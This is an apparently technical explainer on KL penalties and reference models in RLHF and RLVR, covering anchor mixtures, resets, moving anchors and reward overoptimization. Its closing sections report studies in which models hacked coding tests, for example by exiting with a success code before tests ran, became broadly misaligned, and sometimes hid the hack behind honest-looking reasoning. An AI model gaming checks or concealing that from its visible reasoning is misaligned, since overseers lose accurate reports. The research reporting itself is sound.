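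They then repeated the comparison with small language models. The larger anchor was a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, and the smaller was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. With PPO, aligning before distillation was better on every measure. With DPO, aligning first gave higher reward but slightly less variety.

This second test is weaker evidence for the argument about rare behaviour. The two anchors differed in size as well as in what they had lost, and each was also the starting model for its run. The reward came from another model, distilled from the larger anchor at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on common text, so the test rewarded typical sentences. Every sentence also began with the same prompt, "The". The cluster experiment tests the loss of rare behaviour more directly, but it involves no language.

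### Several anchors at once

A developer who wants the range of one model and the refusals of another can penalise distance from both. With reverse KL and weights α₁ and α₂ that sum to one, the objective is

reward − β × ( α₁ × KL(policy || anchor₁) + α₂ × KL(policy || anchor₂) )

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this has the same optimum as a penalty towards a single anchor:

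mixture(y) = anchor₁(y)^α₁ × anchor₂(y)^α₂ / F

F makes the probabilities sum to one. The mixture is geometric because it multiplies the anchors' probabilities instead of adding them. With forward KL, the equivalent single anchor is the ordinary weighted average, α₁ × anchor₁ + α₂ × anchor₂.

The two mixtures give very different results when the anchors disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, the anchors are weighted equally, and the first anchor gives answer B half the time.

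| Second anchor's probability of B | B in the reverse KL mixture | B in the forward KL mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% |

Reverse KL nearly excludes any answer that either anchor nearly excludes, however often the other gives it, whereas forward KL keeps an answer available if either anchor gives it often. An earlier method, MRPO, approximated the reverse KL problem with a harmonic mean, which is even stricter. In the third row of the table, the harmonic mean would give B a probability of only 0.03%.

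The geometric mixture can keep harmful answers rare if one anchor almost never gives them, but an anchor that gives them occasionally has much less influence. The Llama 2 base model gives harmful answers 69% of the time and the chat model 1.5%. If we again treat these rates as probabilities for a single request, an equal geometric mixture gives a harmful answer 16% of the time, ten times as often as the chat model alone. Putting 90% of the weight on the chat model lowers this to 2.4%.

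The same property can suppress good behaviour. If one anchor is a distilled model that has lost a useful skill, adding a second anchor that still has the skill won't fully restore it under reverse KL. The forward KL average would keep the skill, but it would also keep more of each anchor's bad behaviour.

Training code can take a weighted average of the log ratios between the policy and each anchor instead of computing the mixture, but it must run every anchor on each answer. The averaged penalty can't reach zero when the anchors disagree, so a positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has drifted from the mixture. In the third row of the table, the minimum penalty is 0.34 nats.

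## What happens when the anchor moves during training?

As the policy improves during training, it usually moves further from the model it started as, and the penalty for departing from a fixed anchor holds it back more. Some developers therefore update the anchor during training, either by replacing it now and then with a recent copy of the policy (a reference reset) or by letting it follow the policy gradually. The penalty then limits how quickly the model changes, but not necessarily how far it ends up from the original.

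### PPO's limit on each update

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, already ties the policy to a recent version of itself. Training alternates between generating a batch of answers and taking gradient steps on them. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

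A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit, so its gradient drops to zero.

The next batch comes from the updated policy, and ρ starts again at 1. A token that begins at 1% can therefore reach about 1.2% after one batch, 1.4% after two and 38% after twenty. Clipping discourages the policy from changing too much in response to a single batch, but it doesn't limit the total change, so the KL penalty towards the SFT model is meant to do that.

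### Replacing the anchor with the current policy

A hard reset copies the policy's parameters into the anchor, so the KL divergence between them drops to zero before training continues. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, added resets to DPO and called the result TR-DPO (TR for "trust region"). As DPO's weight on a pair of answers falls during training, the loss flattens, which they suspect makes early mistakes hard to reverse. In particular, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability can go to text unlike anything in the training data. A reset returns every pair's weight to ½, a fifty-fold increase for a pair whose weight has fallen to 0.01.

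They also tried a soft update, which changes the anchor's weights after every training step:

anchor ← α × policy + (1 − α) × anchor

For Pythia 2.8B, a hard reset every 512 steps and a soft update with α between 0.5 and 0.6 both worked well. The hard reset lets the anchor fall up to 512 steps behind the policy, whereas the soft update with α = 0.6 keeps it only about one step behind if the policy moves steadily. The soft update therefore resembles PPO's limit more than a long-term anchor.

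Compared with ordinary DPO, updating the anchor raised Pythia 6.9B's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts by 8.4% and Llama 3 8B's score on general benchmarks by 9.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that this lets the model move further from the SFT model, but argue that this is not bad in itself if the results improve.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used resets to continue reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following, using GRPO with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). As training went on, the KL term could still dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team replaced the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's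 memory of past gradients.

Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on Codeforces programming problems. After a reset, training with the same settings improved validation scores again. Over eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

These gains don't isolate the effect of moving the anchor. Clearing the optimiser may have helped too, and later runs also added data, changed the reward, sampled more answers per prompt or allowed longer answers. If the policy has got worse in a way that the validation set doesn't measure, a reset builds that fault into the new anchor.

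### How drift adds up over several resets

Call it a stage when training reaches the optimum for the current anchor and then resets. The first stage ends with the usual closed-form solution, and each later stage multiplies by the same factor again (∝ means "proportional to"):

policy₁(y) ∝ original(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

policy₂(y) ∝ policy₁(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) = original(y) × exp( 2 × r(y) / β )

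policyᵢ(y) ∝ original(y) × exp( r(y) / (β/i) )

After i stages, the policy therefore matches the optimum of a single run against the original anchor with penalty strength β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation.

In the earlier example, the original model gives answer B 1% of the time, and B earns 1 more reward than A. The table shows what happens when β = 1, with reverse KL in nats.

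| Stages | Probability of B | KL from that stage's anchor | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a completed stage can move the policy at most 1/(8β²) nats from that stage's anchor, which is 0.125 nats here. This limit doesn't apply to the total drift, which approaches 4.6 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives B. Training without any penalty would end at the same policy. A chart of KL from the current anchor would never show more than 0.12 nats. Adding up the KL from each of the first five stages gives only 0.31 nats, about 15% of the actual drift over those stages.

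Small reward differences build up too. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores compliance 0.1 higher than refusal. With β = 0.2, one stage raises the rate to 0.16%, and ten stages raise it to 13%.

When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities ideally stays the same however many times the anchor is reset. In practice, limited sampling and shared weights can shift that ratio during training. With a fixed anchor, the penalty pulls the ratio back toward its original value, but after a reset it preserves the shifted ratio.

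### Do resets do more than weaken the penalty?

If resets only weakened the penalty, developers could choose a smaller β instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label comparisons, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels to supply the rewards for GRPO. They also used the gold model to compare the final summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the percentage of these final comparisons that each model won.

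| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models but did not raise it for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They made little difference to DPO, which conflicts with the gains Gorbatovski and colleagues found.

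For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original anchor and lowered β to β/i at stage i, so that the optimum at each stage would match the one with resets. This beat a constant β but fell short of resets. They also compared a run with a fixed anchor and β = 0.06 to a run with resets and β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps, both had reached about the same reward from the smaller reward model, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher. The formula therefore predicted the smaller model's reward fairly well, but not the quality of the summaries.

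The proposed explanation concerns the path that training takes, which the formula leaves out. Right after a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. Later in the stage, the gradient shrinks, the reward becomes less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's weights, and the smaller reward model makes fewer errors on the policy's answers. The next stage therefore starts where the reward model is more accurate, and the new anchor keeps the policy near that region. Lowering β doesn't keep it there, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model. Longer stages gave better results, as this account predicts, though the cost of training limited stages to 200 steps in most experiments. The measurements show that the gradient, the sensitivity and the reward model's errors fall together, but not which of these causes the improvement.

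In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect more from resets, one that applies even when the reward is perfect. Reinforcement learning can make the best answer rarer at first, because it reinforces common answers more strongly than rare ones. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 17% of the time, a nearly-as-good answer (reward 0.9) 73% of the time, and a worthless answer 10% of the time. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer, a small gradient step raises the average reward but lowers the best answer's probability.

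In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training makes that answer exponentially rare. Progress then stalls, because the policy almost never produces the answer it needs to learn from. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty's weight, β, must be small enough to allow a nearly perfect final policy. At that weight, the penalty has little effect until the best answer is already very rare.

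With resets, β can be large. In the three-answer example, one full stage with β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 17% to 19.6%, and further stages raise it more. Huang and colleagues prove that methods of this kind learn efficiently when the original model gives good answers often enough. The proof covers policies that train only a final layer on fixed features, so it suggests, but doesn't guarantee, the same result when a whole language model is trained. Huang and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's training as a practical example of resets, and show that the methods behind the Kimi models use resets implicitly.

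Ackermann and colleagues found no consistent advantage from resets on AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the answers of Qwen 2.5 models with reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed anchor | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |

They repeated the process twice for the 1.5B model, including training new SFT and reward models. Resets lost by 25.1% to 22.3% in one repetition and won by 42.4% to 38.5% in the other, which had the most accurate reward model. The summarisation experiments had used about 278,000 comparisons to train each reward model, compared with 43,000 to 86,000 here. The benefit of resets may therefore depend on a good reward model. If the reward model is poor, the policy can learn to exploit its errors during a stage,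 and the reset makes that behaviour part of the anchor.

### Anchors that follow the policy gradually

An exponential moving average (EMA) avoids sudden resets. The anchor's weights move a small part of the way towards the policy's at each update:

anchor ← η × anchor + (1 − η) × policy

WARP used an EMA anchor for RLHF, and Zhang and Ba adapted the idea to RLVR in their method EMA-PG. They recommend η = 0.99, with an update every ten training steps. At that rate, the original model still makes up 61% of the average after 500 steps but 0.7% after 5,000, so only a short run remains partly tied to it.

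Zhang and Ba use the Fisher matrix to work out how far the policy gets ahead of such an anchor. Take one of the matrix's eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ, and let δ be the gap between policy and anchor in that direction. Let a be the learning rate and g the gradient of the reward. If g and λ stay constant and the anchor updates at every step, then

next δ = (η − a × β × λ) × δ + a × g

The gap settles only if the number multiplying δ lies between −1 and 1. This gives the stability condition for the most sensitive direction:

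a × β × λ_max < 1 + η

If a × β × λ_max is above 1 + η, the penalty overshoots by more each time and training becomes unstable. If it is between η and 1 + η, the gap swings back and forth before settling, and if it is below η, the gap settles smoothly. With EMA-PG's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.001, training would stay stable with a largest eigenvalue of up to nearly 2 billion. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the Adam optimiser rescales the step for each weight.

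The settled gap is

δ = a × g / ( 1 − η + a × β × λ )

The policy can keep moving while its gap from the anchor stays constant, because the anchor moves too. Suppose η = 0.99 and a × β × λ = 0.01. With a fixed anchor, the policy would stop after moving as far as 100 unpenalised steps would take it. With the EMA anchor, it settles 50 unpenalised steps ahead of the anchor, and both models keep moving at half the unpenalised speed. Like resets, the penalty in this model slows drift but doesn't limit it.

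EMA-PG also includes the less noisy KL estimator described earlier, and the search-engine experiments measure its effect separately from the anchor's. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, averaged over three test sets of general questions and four that require combining several facts.

| Method | General questions | Questions combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 47.2 | 19.1 |
| EMA anchor | 51.2 | 22.5 |
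| EMA anchor and new forward KL estimator | 52.8 | 34.5 |

The EMA anchor accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points gained on general questions, but only 3.4 of the 15.4 gained on questions that combine facts. Zhang and Ba also report that the EMA anchor beat a fixed one when both used the new estimator, so the two changes are not just substitutes for each other.

In mathematics, a 1.5B reasoning model's average score on six test sets rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and its OlympiadBench score rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. The paper attributes these gains to the EMA anchor in its experiments section, but to both changes together in its abstract. The model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that its solutions stayed more varied.

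Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, uses a moving average to pull the policy back instead of moving the anchor forward. It periodically replaces the policy with an average of the policy's weights during training, then restarts the average from the original model.

### Blending the original model with the current one

A penalty can also include both the original model and the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF confines each update to policies close to both models. Fewer policies qualify as the two move apart. Their method, DAR, replaces the separate limits with one objective:

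average advantage − β × ( α × KL(policy || original) + (1 − α) × KL(policy || current) )

Here "current" is the policy at the start of the update. As with any pair of reverse KL penalties, this is equivalent to using a single anchor, the geometric mixture

anchor(y) = original(y)^α × current(y)^(1−α) / C

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same blend as the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the two models. The best policy for one update is the blend multiplied by exp(A(y)/β) and rescaled.

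Unlike a series of resets, repeated updates of this kind have a limit. If we look for a policy that the update leaves unchanged, and assume the reward differences between answers stay fixed, the formula gives

policy(y) ∝ original(y) × exp( r(y) / (α × β) )

Keeping a share α of the original model in the anchor therefore has the same final effect as using a fixed anchor with penalty strength α × β. The table uses the earlier example of an answer that starts at 1% and earns 1 more reward, with β = 1.

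| α | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a reset at every update) | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 38% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 (fixed anchor) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The limit can still be very loose. Some tests by He and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which corresponds to a fixed penalty of only 0.005.

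DAR samples answers from the current policy and trains on them with the SFT loss, giving each answer the weight

( original(y) / current(y) )^α × exp( A(y) / β )

A cap of 20 on the weight worked best. With α = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as common as it was in the original model keeps 79% of the weight it would otherwise have, so the pull towards the original is weak.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with feedback from a larger Qwen model, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the model before training. The table gives win rates in percent.

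| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

DAR differs from the other methods in both its training loss and its anchor. A cleaner comparison kept PPO, including its clipping, and added a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This raised the win rate on helpfulness from 80.9% to 90.4%, so the blended anchor seems to help even without DAR's loss.

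DAR also reached a higher reward than the other methods at a given KL. But He and colleagues measured DAR's KL with the blended penalty, which includes distance from the current policy as well as from the original model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAR stayed closer to the original.

Lowering α, the original model's share, improved the results and made answers longer. But without the original model (α = 0), answers became needlessly long and 8% of them did not end properly.

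### What the studies measured about safety

Few of these experiments tested safety. The tests in *Scaling Up RL* and in Zhang and Ba's paper covered reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. Ackermann and colleagues evaluated summaries, general answers and mathematics. Higher scores on such tests don't show that a model kept its earlier alignment, because it can solve more problems while refusing fewer harmful requests.

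DAR's harmlessness scores come closer to a safety test. DAR led GRPO by 0.3 points in the main experiment and by 1.7 points in a second one with Qwen2.5-7B. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, while DAR's gains on summaries and helpfulness were much larger. The training data for this test was conversations about harmful requests, so the scores show that a model can learn harmlessness with a moving anchor, but not that it keeps its refusals while learning something else.

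Gorbatovski and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for harmlessness, coherence, correctness, detail and helpfulness. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, Pythia 2.8B scored better overall with a moving anchor than with a fixed one. But this model, too, had trained on helpful and harmless dialogue. They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

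A more direct test would start with a model that already refuses harmful requests, then train copies of it on mathematics, some with a fixed anchor and others with a moving one. It would measure refusals before every reset and compare copies with equal scores in mathematics. It would also measure KL from a frozen copy of the original model, because KL from the current anchor returns to zero at each reset.

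## Does an anchor prevent reward hacking, and when can it be dropped?

In RLHF, an anchor is meant to limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. The argument assumes that the anchor rarely does anything harmful and that a policy can't do much harm while it stays close to the anchor. This reason for using an anchor is much weaker when a program checks the answers, because the program applies the same test however far the policy has moved.

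### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before reward hacking begins. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, as in the summarisation tests of reference resets. With 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, they trained and tested proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a GPT-3 policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the policy's answers really were.

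The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b in each formula depend on the method and the reward model. Under the reinforcement learning formula, all the improvement is gone by the time KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Under the best-of-n formula, it is gone at four times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score.

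Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy got a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL didn't improve. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. The later summarisation experiments with reference resets beat every fixed β on gold score, so training choices can shift the curve.

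If the penalty acts like early stopping, choosing β is hard for the same reason as choosing when to stop. The proxy score doesn't show where actual quality peaks, so a developer needs another way to check quality. They also can't copy a safe KL from another method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

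### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can hack its reward while staying extremely close to the anchor. The paper models the proxy reward as true value plus error. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

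Suppose the proxy reward's error on the anchor's answers is heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. A policy could give answers with errors above t with probability 1/t and otherwise behave like the anchor. This would raise the average proxy reward by 1.3 to 1.5 at every t in the table below. If the error were light-tailed instead, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the same change would raise the average proxy reward by 1. The table gives the reverse KL in nats.

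| t | Share of answers with an error above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can hack less often but more severely, so that its KL shrinks towards zero while the reward stays high. True value hardly changes, because nearly all the policy's answers are still ones the anchor would usually give. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however high the target reward and however small the KL. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist for these rewards, because the constant Z would be infinite.

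If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B, and both looked light-tailed. They used the models to score tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was a very inefficient hack. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

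Training also won't necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL would more likely grow together, which could allow true value to grow as well. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler's controller did. A policy trained this way can make its hacks more severe and still meet the target by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

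Limiting the reward prevents this kind of failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inequality that Luo and colleagues used for forgetting applies, so a model with a small KL from the anchor can have an average reward only slightly above the anchor's. But a limit can also introduce errors. A trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both received the minimum reward.

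The favourable result for light tails is also limited, because it assumes that errors are independent of true value. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

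### When the anchor is an imitation

A base model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and an SFT model imitates its example answers. Developers may trust those people but can only anchor to a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

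Suppose a model trained on people's text matches them except that it takes some harmful action 1% of the time, and they never take it. Training on their text reduces the forward KL from the people to the model, which is only about 0.01 nats here. If this model is the anchor, a policy identical to it has zero KL from the anchor but infinite reverse KL from the people.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the people until some event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, the data can't rule this program out. If the instructions for switching add 30 bits, the program has about 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the one that only imitates people. A policy that follows it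 therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 21 nats from the imitator, no matter how long it runs after the switch.

More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B, a base model. One copy played a student, and they used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play the teacher. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as rated by a sentiment classifier. The anchor was Mixtral. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a good strategy or too strong for the policy to learn anything. So they built a policy that couldn't exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

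The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, because after those, more silence was likely under Mixtral itself. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average KL per token stays low.

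The policy was within 10 nats of the model that imitated teachers. It would be that close to real teachers only if about one in 22,000 of them responded to a student with repeated silence, which Cohen and colleagues doubt. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the model.

The proof applies to an imitator that no computer can run. The danger arises only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent takes control of its own reward. The experiment shows that a policy can switch an imitator to a simple habit while diverging little from it, but not that reward-maximising strategies are usually simple, which the argument also depends on. An anchor trained with reinforcement learning is no longer a pure imitator, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

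None of this makes KL a worse choice than other distances. Cohen and colleagues show that with a limit on total variation, another such distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the anchor perfectly copies the people it imitates. They would keep the KL penalty and change the anchor. Their anchor gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. If two such hypotheses give an action 5% and 0%, the anchor gives it 0%. With high probability, a model that stays close to this anchor is at least as close to the people. But nobody has a practical way to build the anchor, and it would sometimes stop and wait for a human.

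### Why many RLVR recipes have no anchor

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rules that checked accuracy and format. According to its report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because they may be hacked during large-scale reinforcement learning. The main RLHF argument for an anchor is much weaker when a program supplies the reward.

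*Olmo 3* omits the KL term from reinforcement learning to restrict updates less, and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation or instability. It calls this common practice and cites GLM-4.5, a 2025 model from Zhipu AI, as one precedent.

Another reason to drop the penalty is to save memory, since it requires running a frozen copy of the anchor alongside the policy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, dropped it because the policy and the anchor didn't fit together on its two H100 GPUs. *R³L* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for agents, also omits the penalty and mentions the savings in memory and computation.

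The practice has spread beyond mathematics. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs of an Nvidia model on tasks including software engineering, tool use and work with documents. None used a KL or entropy term. Three instead used a reward adjusted to discourage particular habits, such as overlong answers or persisting too long with a task. Adjusting the reward targets a known fault directly, but it can't help with a hack that nobody has noticed.

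The penalty may also protect against forgetting, so a recipe that drops it needs another safeguard. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on one type of task at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 task environments together gave stable gains. Two of those environments were for safety, one rewarding resistance to jailbreaks and the other discouraging needless refusals.

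### Why others keep the penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL penalty but varies its strength by domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. The same training run also covers general tasks, where a language model scores answers against a rubric, so the usual argument for an anchor still applies to those tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also corrected the K3 estimator, which has the gradient of forward KL when used in the loss. It multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. This gives the correct gradient for reverse KL and avoids very large updates. If a sampled token is 1,000 times as likely under the anchor as under the current policy, plain K3 gives the token's update a weight of 999, while the corrected version gives it a weight of 6.9 if the current policy wrote the answer.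 According to DeepSeek, the noisy updates from plain K3 could accumulate and make training unstable. The estimator may therefore explain some of the problems people have had with KL penalties.

DeepSeek's later models seem to have kept much of this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialists using GRPO with settings close to those of earlier models, so it probably still uses the penalty in some domains. It then combines the specialists by on-policy distillation instead of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. The main distillation loss already measures distance from another model, but that model is a teacher. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same broad recipe with no new algorithms and attributes nearly all its gains to better data and training environments.

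Moonshot's Kimi models are the usual counterexample to the trend of dropping the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping it for stability, in contrast to GLM-4.5 and Olmo.

Evidence that a KL term stabilizes training can mislead if it doesn't distinguish a fixed anchor from a recent policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. But those models were trained from scratch, and the term measured distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. The result supports limiting each update, which clipping also does, but provides little evidence about whether to stay near an SFT model.

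### Hacking a program that checks answers

A program that checks answers can't misjudge them in the way a reward model does, but a policy may still find a way to pass the program's test without doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack their coding tests also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and varied the KL penalty (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

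The training environment used difficult programming problems and had three deliberate weaknesses, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. Two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models trained with a β of 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four learned to hack under most of these settings.

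A rough calculation shows why the penalty was unlikely to prevent hacking. Passing the tests earned 4 points. If the anchor used a hack once in a billion answers, a model that always used it would have a divergence of 20.7 nats, which is a penalty of 0.41 points at a β of 0.02. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so these numbers don't apply exactly to training, but a penalty this weak could hardly outweigh the reward. The anchors had also just been given a description of the hacks, so they probably used them much more often than once in a billion answers, which would make the penalty even smaller.

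The penalty did change what the models wrote. With β = 0.02, Olmo 32B more often hacked the tests while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without a penalty, it tended to reason openly about the hack. Golechha and colleagues say that MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't describe this effect. One possible reason is that a hack takes only a few tokens of code, while reasoning about it adds many tokens that the anchor would be unlikely to write. A developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking could be worse off with the penalty.

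In runs where the model reasoned about the hack, Golechha and colleagues saw more emergent misalignment without the penalty. They suggest that models that hacked without this reasoning may have just memorised the trick. Misalignment wasn't always higher without the penalty, though. Olmo 7B's average misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with a β of 0.02.

### Rules and judges compared

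Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A rule checked the answer in one set of runs, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct acted as a judge in the other. The judge received the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the trained Qwen 2.5 models' percentage accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularisation is the paper's alternative to a KL penalty.

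| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

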